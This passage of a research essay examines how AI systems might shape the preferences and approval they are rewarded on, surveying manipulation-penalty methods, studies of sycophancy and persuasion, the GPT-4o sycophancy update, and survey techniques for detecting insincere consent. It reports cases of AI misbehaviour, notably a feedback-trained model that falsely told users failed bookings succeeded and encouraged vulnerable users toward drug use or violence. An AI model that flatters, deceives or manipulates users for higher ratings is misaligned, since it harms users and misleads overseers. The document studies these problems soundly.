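| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender moved users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. Users liked what they got, but would have been indifferent to it before their tastes changed. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced the score for current preferences by about 30%, which is more than the "slight expense" the paper describes. The higher figures in the bottom two rows are less impressive than they look, because the researchers trained the second system to improve those measures. They also deliberately set up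 the simulation so that a recommender could do better by manipulating users.

A real company would have to estimate preferences from clicks. When the researchers did this, the unpenalised recommender's score in the bottom row was +2.05 instead of −1.09. The estimates still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one overall. But a company that estimated the bottom-row score for the unpenalised recommender alone could have concluded that this manipulative system was harmless.

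The method requires the designer to know how preferences show up in choices, how they would change under a recommender nobody has tried yet, and which changes are acceptable. The last is the hardest because prediction alone can't settle it. Using initial preferences as the baseline penalises a system for helping someone discover jazz. Using random recommendations as the baseline also has problems, because they influence people too and aren't chosen for being good for users.

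In the inbox example, the effect of a penalty depends on the baseline. Suppose the company penalizes the assistant for every percentage point by which acceptance differs from the baseline. The assistant earns 6.5 more by asking the loaded question than the neutral one, because acceptance rises by 65 points. If the baseline is the neutral question's 30%, any penalty above 0.1 per point removes the incentive to ask the loaded question. But if the baseline is the company's existing window, which 95% of users accept, the assistant is penalized for asking the neutral question instead.

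### Removing the incentive that runs through the person

Another approach is to avoid rewarding the system for changing people. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if arrows lead from its decision to that thing and on to its score. They call part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if designers can't easily say what it should be like and deliberate interference could easily damage it.

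A path-specific objective leaves out any reward that reaches the agent through the delicate part. If Z is the user's preferences, a is the action under consideration and ā is a default action, an ordinary agent chooses a to maximise

U(a, Z under a)

and the path-specific agent maximises

U(a, Z under ā)

It therefore evaluates each action as though her preferences had developed as they would have under the default.

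In one test, a simulated agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but someone is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if he would still be standing there after a push, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

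Farquhar and colleagues treat Armstrong's method as a special case of theirs, and it has the same effect on the inbox question. The company would score the assistant on the answer each user would have given to the neutral question, so the loaded wording would not raise its score. But the assistant would have no reason to prefer the neutral wording either. If the loaded question were shorter, and brevity added a fraction of a point, the assistant would use the loaded one and the 65% would still say yes. The assistant would also get no credit for correcting a misunderstanding that had led willing users to refuse, because the method removes the reward for honest explanation as well as for manipulation.

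Removing a system's incentive to influence people therefore protects them only if they are what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. The simulated users in their second experiment were not stable, because they became more interested in whatever topics a recommender showed them. A path-specific objective slowed the change in their preferences without noticeably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, but it didn't stop the change, and even random recommendations caused some.

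The ice-cream agent's design seems to have another weakness, because the agent takes the man's position as given at each step, even if it accidentally put him in the river. An assistant built the same way wouldn't try to make a user dependent on it, but if she became dependent as a side effect, it could take her dependence as the starting point for its next decision. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping her original preferences as the baseline, but the assistant would then ignore any good reasons she later has for changing her mind.

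To use the method, the designer also needs a correct causal diagram, some way of observing preferences, and a defensible default. Experiments generally can't identify the necessary effects over more than one step, so the designer has to rely on simulation or further assumptions. It is much harder to know how someone's tastes would have developed over three years without an assistant than to compare two wordings of a question. Deciding what counts as delicate is also ethically complicated, according to the paper.

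### A limit on influence

In the workshop paper *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that designers should limit an AI system's influence instead of trying to eliminate it, because preferences always develop through interaction with tools and other people.

Their rule compares the user's expected preferences under the AI system's policy, π, with her expected preferences under a baseline policy, π₀:

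Δ(t) = distance between E[θₜ under π] and E[θₜ under π₀]

Here θₜ stands for her preferences at time t. The difference at any moment must stay below one limit, and the total over time must stay below another. Kanwal and Tran add four requirements. The system should avoid setting her short-term wants against her deeper values, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, keep her options open when her preferences are uncertain, and act in ways she will endorse afterwards.

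This improves on the rule that permits only inaction for Bob, since a tutor or therapist who could never change anyone would be useless. The framework also separates how a system presents options from which actions it chooses, which makes it easier to hold a company responsible for a window that presents options in a biased way. But Kanwal and Tran don't test the framework on users or in simulation, and they don't specify how large the limits should be.

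They also leave the baseline open, saying it should depend on the context. They suggest that minimal intervention might suit some systems, while an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. They acknowledge that using no intervention as the baseline is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. These remarks are sensible, but they restate the baseline problem without solving it.

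Another weakness of the formula is that it compares averages. If preferences are numbers on a scale, a system that is equally likely to push a user far to the left or far to the right leaves her expected position unchanged, so the measured influence is zero. Requiring her to endorse the result afterwards raises the same problem as Bob's final preferences, because the system may have shaped the person who endorses it. The limit on influence should restrain this, but how well it works depends on the baseline.

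For the email assistant, the baseline could be a version that never mentions email access, or one that mentions it once, truthfully, along with the clause about training. The company's month of scheduled remarks would count as a large influence measured against either baseline, but a single honest explanation would use up part of the limit under the first and none of it under the second. The second seems better for consent, because users need to know about an offer before they can accept or refuse it. But if the company chooses the baseline, it can choose one close to what it already does.

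## Evidence that AI systems shape the approval they receive

The recommender that converted Bob to conspiracy theories and the assistant that learned to ask a loaded question were both hypothetical. Whether real AI systems do anything similar depends on three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that users approve of responses that may harm their judgement, that training on approval produces more such responses, and that AI can change the opinions that other people later count as support.

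### What users rate highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really hers, or her actions don't fit her values. In one of their examples, someone who cares about a local forest is short of time and asks an AI to write her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position, her action doesn't fit her values, even though her beliefs and values haven't changed.

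The researchers could see what people typed but not what they valued, so they mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could have these effects. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

| Kind of potential | A severe case | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
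| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of her life | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates come from a summary by Anthropic, which puts mild cases at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion, according to Sharma and colleagues. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

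The rates are approximate. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a rating of "mild" instead of "none", or "moderate" instead of "severe", would count as within one level.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential of each of the three kinds. A thumbs-up therefore gives a developer no reason to become less suspicious of a conversation.

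Timing could explain some of the difference. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Flagged conversations also became more common, especially after May 2025, so many of them come from months when users were giving higher ratings overall. If flagged conversations were twice as common from June onwards as before, this alone would put their approval rate about one percentage point above average. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, but that doesn't rule out an effect of timing.

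The data are also observational. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different response. People who click the rating buttons may not be typical users.

The researchers also looked for signs that users had actually been harmed. Users who had apparently acted against their own values gave ratings well below average, while those who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave ratings above average. However, the signs of a regretted action included remarks like "it wasn't me", and the signs of a false belief included remarks like "you've opened my eyes". Such remarks already suggest disapproval or approval, so the ratings are weak evidence that people notice when an AI has led them to do something wrong but not when it has misled them about the facts.

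Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users may want to defer to the AI. Most users in the flagged conversations had asked for what they got, with questions like "what should I do?" In one of the paper's test conversations, a user has a report due, hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon, and asks the AI to just decide what comes next. The response that the paper classes as disempowering says to eat something immediately, take a short break, and then work for 45 minutes. The alternative gives much the same advice but then asks which option sounds more doable. Many people in that situation would reasonably prefer the first response. Someone who lets an AI decide the order of her chores has probably lost nothing she values, but that is harder to say of someone who asks an AI whether to leave her husband and follows its answer.

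Experiments can rule out some of these other explanations. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues had about 1,600 people consider personal conflicts using AI responses that either took their side or didn't. People who got the flattering responses became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those responses as better and were more willing to use the AI again. Because the researchers assigned the responses at random, differences between the users can't explain these results. Some participants may well have been right, but the flattering responses would have taken their side either way.

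### What happens when ratings become the reward

If users give high ratings to responses like these, a developer who trains on ratings may get more of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to play the users and give feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on the conversations with the best and worst ratings.

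Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage users who wanted support for drug use or violence. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and rated this response more highly. On political questions, it agreed with users however extreme their views.

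At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them while treating everyone else normally.

Behaviour like this is hard to detect. Suppose it raises the share of positive ratings among the vulnerable 2% from 50% to 90%. The overall share rises by only 0.8 percentage points, and a tester who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. In the experiment, the retrained model often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). More safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much. Using another model to filter out bad conversations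 worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The experiment made targeting fairly easy because background notes on the vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users don't come with such notes, although an assistant that remembers months of conversations may have something similar. The model was also tiny by current standards, and no ratings came from humans. So this early result shows what training can do if some users reward harmful responses, but not how often this happens in real products.

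Later work explains why the effect can be large. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that whether training makes a model more agreeable depends on the covariance between agreeing with the user and getting a high reward. If a model agrees with users in a share a of its answers before training, this covariance is

a(1 − a) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for not agreeing)

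To a first approximation, then, training makes the model more agreeable if agreeing answers get a higher reward on average.

Even a slight preference for agreement among annotators can make a model agree with users much more often. Suppose a model agrees with users 40% of the time, and annotators comparing an agreeing answer with a disagreeing one choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing answer's reward is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The standard training method maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour. If all agreeing answers get one reward and all other answers another, this method multiplies the odds of agreement, initially 0.4/0.6, by 1.5 to the power k, where k is the weight the developer gives to reward relative to the penalty.

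| Weight on reward (k) | Share of answers that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 97% |

The annotators preferred agreement by only three to two, but a model trained hard enough on their choices will agree with nearly everyone. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop it from increasing, which would be 0.41 in this example. To use this penalty, a developer needs a reliable way to recognise unwarranted agreement, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault.

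Sycophancy may have sources other than training on approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites research that found it in models before any training on human feedback, although another researcher could not reproduce this with OpenAI's models. It also cites a study in which eleven models supported whichever side the user was on in 48% of moral conflicts. Training on approval could amplify sycophancy that a model already has.

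Selecting answers with a reward model doesn't always make disempowering answers more common. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond to each one 32 times, and selected the responses that one of Anthropic's reward models scored highest. This made little difference to the share of disempowering answers. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset whatever users' ratings alone would have encouraged. The result suggests that training on human preferences need not make answers more disempowering, though this reward model didn't make them much less so either.

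The number of flagged conversations in Anthropic's feedback data grew gradually. Sharma and colleagues say the increase could reflect changes in who gives ratings or in how comfortable people are discussing their problems, so it isn't conclusive evidence that AI systems shape the approval they receive.

### The GPT-4o update

In the best-known real case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

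OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as one of the rewards in training. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this new reward weakened the influence of the other rewards. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Ratings also helped to get the update released. Before the launch, OpenAI compared the new version with the old one on a sample of users. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, the comparisons measured how long people used the model and whether they clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and it went ahead because the results from users were favourable.

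The company had therefore trained the model partly on users' ratings and then used ratings to check whether the training had worked. If users like being flattered, both steps will favour a model that flatters them. Asking people to review their ratings might not have revealed the problem either, since Wu's annotators rarely reported it when someone had swapped their choices.

OpenAI's account is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the update combined several changes and no outsider could retrain the model without the ratings to see whether the flattery went away. Still, the company had the best access to the evidence, and it blamed its own decisions. The quick complaints also suggest that a model can do well on ratings of single answers and still annoy people who use it all week, because compliments may become irritating when repeated.

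OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users like an answer at first and later regret it, but it won't help if a product gradually changes what satisfies them.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Many users loved GPT-4o even without the April update. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 but quickly brought it back because subscribers objected. OpenAI (2026) said these users had wanted more time to adapt and had preferred GPT-4o's way of talking. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February, though software developers could still use it.

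A campaign called #keep4o tried to stop this. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users were planning protests outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The campaign's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust".

It is hard to tell how many people felt this way. One petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, had 1,196 signatures. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. But people with free accounts couldn't choose it, and subscribers got a newer model unless they switched, so this figure probably understates how many people would have liked to use it.

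There are good reasons to discount the campaigners' enthusiasm. OpenAI had shaped GPT-4o with users' ratings, and a model trained to please people would probably win their affection whether or not it helped them. *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026), a report sympathetic to the campaign, sorted users' posts by their reasons for keeping the model. The most common reason, given in 4,951 posts (36%), was a trusted relationship with it. Another petition, *OpenAI should not discontinue ChatGPT model 4o*, says that many people relied on the model to manage stress, anxiety and isolation. Someone who depends on a product this way may find it hard to refuse its terms. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being.

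But the campaigners may have known what they wanted. Many had tried the newer models, and the writers of 18% of the posts in the report said that the replacements were no substitute. Elster's check, whether a person was free to choose otherwise, therefore counts in their favour. They could also have read OpenAI's account of how ratings had made GPT-4o too agreeable. Anyone who knew this and still wanted the model would pass Bernard Williams's test for beliefs. OpenAI had not staged the campaign either, since it wanted to retire the model.

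Human friendships also often begin because someone is pleasant to us, and we don't usually consider those friendships suspect. About 6% of the demands in the report were that people stop treating users as ill for valuing a relationship with an AI. That is reasonable. A person can think carefully about an attachment and decide to keep it, even if a company profited from its formation.

The campaign is good evidence that its members wanted GPT-4o, but much weaker evidence that the model was good for them, and very little evidence of what everyone else wanted. Joining the campaign also did not give OpenAI permission for anything else, such as training on members' conversations.

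### Opinions changed by AI

The campaigners already had strong feelings about the product. AI can also change what people think about subsidies, immigration or a new law, and a pollster will then record the changed views as public opinion.

In the largest experiments on this, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of nineteen language models about political issues, 707 in all. The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. Their most persuasive setup moved people about 16 points on average, and about 26 points if they had initially disagreed. These figures are average shifts in strength of agreement, not percentages of people who changed sides.

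Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it which strategy to use made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person made little difference. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. About 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive setup were inaccurate.

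A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect on their opinions remained. At that rate, a ten-point shift shrinks to about four points. That is a substantial lasting effect for a single conversation, but someone seeking approval can get more of it by asking immediately, because the change of mind has to last only until the vote or click is recorded.

A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), compared AI with human persuaders. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts had chosen their issues, researched them in advance, practised for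 hours and stood to win £1,000.

AI's advantage seems to come mainly from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. Canvassers usually work face to face, so they may have been less effective in typed conversations.

The last experiment measured behaviour as well as opinions. AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children, and the charity keeps that money even if the donors' change of opinion fades over the following month.

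People in these experiments had agreed to talk to a persuader, and in everyday life they might have ended the conversation. Most assistants also have no instructions to persuade anyone. In a 2023 study closer to normal use, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short piece on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested phrases favouring one side. The suggestions changed what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

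These experiments show that AI can change the opinions that polls measure, but not that any company has used AI this way to win support for its own products.

An opinion can be valid even if an AI changed it, since the earlier opinion had causes too. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4, which gave them evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. A fact-checker found almost all of the AI's claims to be true. Getting these facts from a machine doesn't make people's new opinions less genuine than their old ones.

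Information was important to persuasion in Hackenburg's experiments. This counts partly in the AI's favour, because learning relevant facts is one of the best reasons to change one's mind. A donor who learns what a charity does, knows that the AI is raising money for it and can easily say no has validly chosen to give. But if a persuader makes twenty factual claims in ten minutes and six are false, people have no realistic way to find out which six. A yes based on a false claim that mattered to the decision fails the understanding condition.

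An AI can also mislead people using only true statements. The email assistant could accurately describe every benefit of access to the user's messages without mentioning the training. If it did mention the training but chose its other points because they got the most acceptances, it would be harder to judge whether the user's consent was valid. People often give valid consent after hearing a one-sided argument, usually because they know that the speaker is trying to sell them something. A user who has asked the same assistant to check her facts for three years may not realise that it is now trying to persuade her.

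## Tests that separate willing agreement from an empty yes

Anyone who suspects that a yes is empty can test it. Each test checks only one or two of the channel conditions, so it can miss failures of the others.

| Test | Condition it checks | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised presentation | Refusal: whether the screen decided the answer | A fact that every version of the screen leaves out |
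| List experiment | Refusal: whether people hide their opposition | Which people hid it, or why the others are sincere |
| Comprehension check | Understanding, and scope if it asks what the person permitted | Pressure to say yes |
| Delayed re-asking and withdrawal rates | Refusal, including later withdrawal, and recording | Whether a later no is a change of mind |
| Comparison with unexposed people | Independence | Whether the influence was honest |
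| Deliberative poll | Understanding | What people who didn't take part have agreed to |

None of them shows who submitted the response. To check that, somebody has to contact the people named, as the South Coast agency did with its commenters.

### Randomised presentation

Suppose the company shows half of its users, chosen at random, a window that favours connecting their email, and shows the other half a window that favours declining. In the first group 90% say yes, and in the second 30% do. No user saw both windows, so the company can't point to anyone whose answer depended on the screen. But chance alone decided who saw which window, so the two groups should be alike, and the company can work out how many users of each kind it has:

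- 30% say yes on either screen, since they accept even when the screen favours refusing.
- 10% say no on either screen, since they refuse even when it favours accepting.
- The other 60% follow the screen.

The people in the first two groups are consistent choosers, meaning that they make the same choice whichever option the presentation favours. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to estimate what these people want. If Y₁ is the share who accept when the screen favours yes and Y₀ the share who accept when it favours no, then

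share of consistent choosers who prefer yes = Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁)

which here is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. Simply averaging the results from the two screens would give 60%, because it counts half of the people who follow the screen as supporters and half as opponents.

The method needs four assumptions:

1. The screen doesn't change what people want, only what they choose.
2. The people who see one screen are like the people who see the other.
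3. Anyone who would make the same choice on both screens wants what she chooses.
4. Nobody does the opposite of what the screen favours.

The first assumption fails if users treat the large button as advice from someone who knows better, because the button then gives them a reason to accept. Random assignment satisfies the second. The third fails when people make the same mistake on both screens. If both windows hide the clause about training, the 30% who always accept may all be wrong about what they are accepting, and the formula will still count them as willing.

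The fourth assumption rules out contrarians, who accept only when the screen favours refusing. If 10% of users were contrarians, the company could get the same 90% and 30% acceptance rates with 20% who always accept, 70% who follow the screen and nobody who always refuses. All the consistent choosers would then prefer yes. So without the fourth assumption, 75% is only the minimum share of consistent choosers who prefer yes.

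Contrarians can also make a screen's design seem to matter very little. Suppose 60% of users accept on one screen and 55% on the other. In principle, 45% could be doing what each screen encourages and 40% doing the opposite, with only 15% accepting on both. The other 85% might all prefer to refuse, even though a majority accepted each time. It's unlikely that 40% of people would defy a button, but some might if they distrusted the company.

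### The people who follow the screen

It would be a mistake for the company to announce that 75% of its users want the feature, because that figure describes only the 40% who are consistent choosers. If f is the share of screen-followers who prefer yes, the share of all users who do is

0.30 + 0.60 × f

Anywhere from none to all of the followers could want the feature, so between 30% and 90% of users want it. A majority of users want it if more than a third of the followers do, but this test doesn't directly measure what followers want.

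Followers may well differ from consistent choosers, and Goldin and Reck describe two reasons. One is that some people are generally more attentive than others, perhaps because of their education or experience, and the same background may affect what they want. The other is that people make more effort when more is at stake for them. If the users who want the feature want it badly, while those who would rather not have it are only a little uneasy, those who want it will find the small button and the rest will go along with the big one. Support would then be 75% among consistent choosers and much lower among followers. If only 20% of followers preferred yes, support among all users would be 42%.

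Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American firm that changed its pension plan in April 1998. Before the change, new employees had to sign up, and 49.1% were in the plan. Afterwards the firm enrolled them unless they opted out, and 85.9% were in it. The firm didn't randomly assign employees to the two systems, but people hired before and after the change were similar in age, pay and other respects. On these figures, 63.2% of employees were consistent choosers, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol.

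The estimate for everyone else depends on what one assumes about them.

| Assumption about employees who followed the default | Share of them preferring to enrol | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 49% to 86% |
| They are like the consistent choosers | 78% | 78% |
| They are like consistent choosers of the same age, sex, race and pay | 71% | 75% |
| Within each such group, they followed the default because they had less at stake | 56% | 69% |

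Groups with more consistent choosers were also keener on the pension, which counts against the second row. All three specific assumptions imply that most employees wanted the pension. That is fairly reassuring for automatic enrolment, though the employer matched half of people's contributions, which is a better offer than most pop-ups contain.

Researchers can use a screen with no preset answer to test whether the preferences of consistent choosers, who pick the same option whatever the default, also hold for people who follow the default. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) does this with data from an experiment in which about 600 people said whether they would get a COVID-19 vaccine. The share choosing to stay unvaccinated was 34.2% when that was the preset answer, 30.3% when vaccination was the preset answer, and 33.5% when there was no preset. Goldin and Reck's formula gives 31.5% for the consistent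 choosers. But if the answers given without a preset show what people really wanted, about 82% of those who followed the default preferred to stay unvaccinated, and an official who extended the consistent choosers' preferences to everybody would have picked the wrong default for most of them.

The 82% is very uncertain because it comes from dividing one small difference by another. Each screen had only about 200 people, so a difference of four percentage points between screens could easily be due to chance. The experiment is evidence that followers can differ from consistent choosers, but weaker evidence that they usually do.

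*Time is Knowledge* also proposes a method based on how long people take to answer. People tend to choose more slowly the closer they are to indifferent. If the two defaults push equally hard in opposite directions, an indifferent person will take as long to accept one as the other, and researchers can use that time to estimate how many people prefer each option. The method predicted 33.8%, close to the neutral screen's 33.5%. When the researchers redrew the sample 5,000 times, this method came closest in 57% of the draws, compared with 22.5% for Goldin and Reck's formula. To use it, a company would have to record response times and be confident that its two screens were equally slanted.

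The company can also test what happens when it helps some users choose more carefully. Suppose it shows the two windows to new groups, with the clutter removed and more time to decide, and acceptance is now 65% on one screen and 35% on the other. Then 35% always accept and 35% always refuse, so 30% of users have stopped following the screen. Those 30% consist of 5 percentage points who now always accept and 25 who now always refuse. Among users who needed help to choose consistently, then, only a sixth wanted the feature, compared with three-quarters of those who didn't need help. Goldin and Reck call the extra help a decision quality instrument. It must not change what people want, and the company still learns nothing about the other 30%, who continue to follow the screen.

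A drawback of these tests is that some users have to see a slanted window. The company shouldn't treat those users' clicks as permission. It could ask them again properly before it connects anything.

### List experiments

A screen test doesn't help much when people know what they want but are afraid to say so. Suppose the company asks its staff whether they support the plan to train on customers' email, and 85% say yes to a manager who might hold a no against them.

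In a list experiment, a researcher randomly divides the staff into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I would like a longer lunch break". The second sees the same three plus "I support the plan to train on customers' email". Employees report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones, so nobody can tell from an answer of "two" whether the employee supports the plan.

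If the average is 1.90 in the first group and 2.55 in the second, the extra statement must account for the difference, so support for the plan is 2.55 − 1.90 = 0.65, or 65%. That is 20 points below the support found by asking directly.

Privacy makes the estimate less precise, because the harmless statements add variation that has nothing to do with the plan. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their answers, the 95% margin of error is

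1.96 × √(1/1000 + 1/1000) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 points, so support could be anywhere from 56% to 74%. Asking 1,000 people directly gives a margin of about 2 points. A list experiment would need roughly 16,000 people per group to match it.

*Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies the technique to language models, states the technique's two main assumptions. Adding the sensitive statement must not change how people answer the others, and people must report their totals truthfully. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) shows that if some people misreport even in this format, the difference between the averages is generally biased. An employee's total also reveals whether she supports the plan if she agrees with all four statements or none of them. Researchers therefore try to choose harmless statements so that few people would accept all of them or reject all of them. Another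 problem in face-to-face interviews is that some people count the items on their fingers.

### Is Putin popular?

The best-known use of the method concerns the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, whose approval ratings might reflect fear. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) reports list experiments run in Russia in early 2015, with about 1,600 people in each survey. The harmless items were three other politicians. In January, people shown only those three supported 1.11 of them on average, and people also shown Putin supported 1.92 of the four. The difference implies 81% support for Putin, compared with 86% when interviewers asked directly. A second list, made up of past leaders, gave 79%. The gaps between the list and direct results were small enough to be chance, and the researchers concluded that most of the support was sincere.

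The same researchers tried again from late 2020 and found much larger gaps. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports list estimates 9 to 23 points below the direct ones. These gaps don't by themselves show that many more people were lying to pollsters, even though Russia had become more repressive in the meantime.

But they had also run the experiment on people about whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie, including Fidel Castro of Cuba, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had run for president as a Communist. These placebo lists also showed large gaps.

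| Person and date | Direct question | List estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40% | 23 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

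The drop in Castro's rating is probably due to artificial deflation, in which people undercount longer lists, perhaps because they lose track or hurry. It is hard to believe that a fifth of Russians were hiding their dislike of him. Careless answering that only pulled every estimate towards 50% wouldn't explain the drop either, because his rating started above 50% and fell well below it.

Subtracting the placebo's gap from Putin's to correct for deflation gives results too imprecise to mean much, because each gap has a margin of error of about 9 points. In June 2022 the subtraction leaves 7 points of possible lying. With a different set of harmless items, the gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, which leaves minus 2. As a proportion of direct support, the June 2022 losses in the table are almost identical, at about a quarter for each man.

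Just after the opposition politician Alexei Navalny was arrested in early 2021, 20% of people said they supported him when asked directly, and list experiments gave estimates of 21% and 15%. If deflation lowers the estimates from every list, his real support must have been higher than the direct question suggested, which is plausible because supporting him was risky. If it affects lists about some politicians but not others, these experiments can't measure anyone's popularity.

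Frye and colleagues think that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls said, though they can't rule out some falsification. They recommend adding a placebo list to any list experiment on a political figure. They write that without one, they might have made very strong and possibly very wrong claims.

Researchers used lists in two online surveys in China, in June and November 2020, each of about 2,000 people. Asked directly in June, 94% of respondents supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but support was 65% to 70% when measured with the lists. More than 85% agreed that China's system of government is best when asked directly, compared with just over 50% through the lists. Across the questions, people seemed to overstate their support for the government by about 25 to 30 points. Nearly 40% said through the lists that fear kept them from protesting, whereas hardly anyone appeared to feel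 this way when asked directly.

The researchers treat their estimates of support as upper limits, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either. Deflation, the undercounting that lists can cause, would instead make support look lower than it is, and the Russian placebo lists produced gaps of up to 31 points with no fear involved. Deflation would not easily explain the answers about protest, though, because it should make fear look rarer and the lists made it look more common. I think the Chinese results are good evidence that some people hide their opinions, but much weaker evidence of how many do.

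Even an accurate list experiment wouldn't show why the remaining supporters are sincere. A government that controls the schools and the news might get high support in one.

### Comprehension checks

A company can check whether users understood its offer by asking them, for example, "What will we do with your messages besides answering your questions?" The share who answer correctly is only an estimate of the share who understood, because some people guess right and others know the answer but misread the question.

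Suppose 60% pass. Of those who understand, 90% would pass, and of those who don't, 20% would, as they might by guessing among five answers. If u is the share who understand, then

0.60 = 0.90u + 0.20(1 − u)

u = (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 0.57

So 57% understand. The same correction gave w, the share of willing people. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the correction fails when people with and without a disease are equally likely to test positive, because it then divides by zero.

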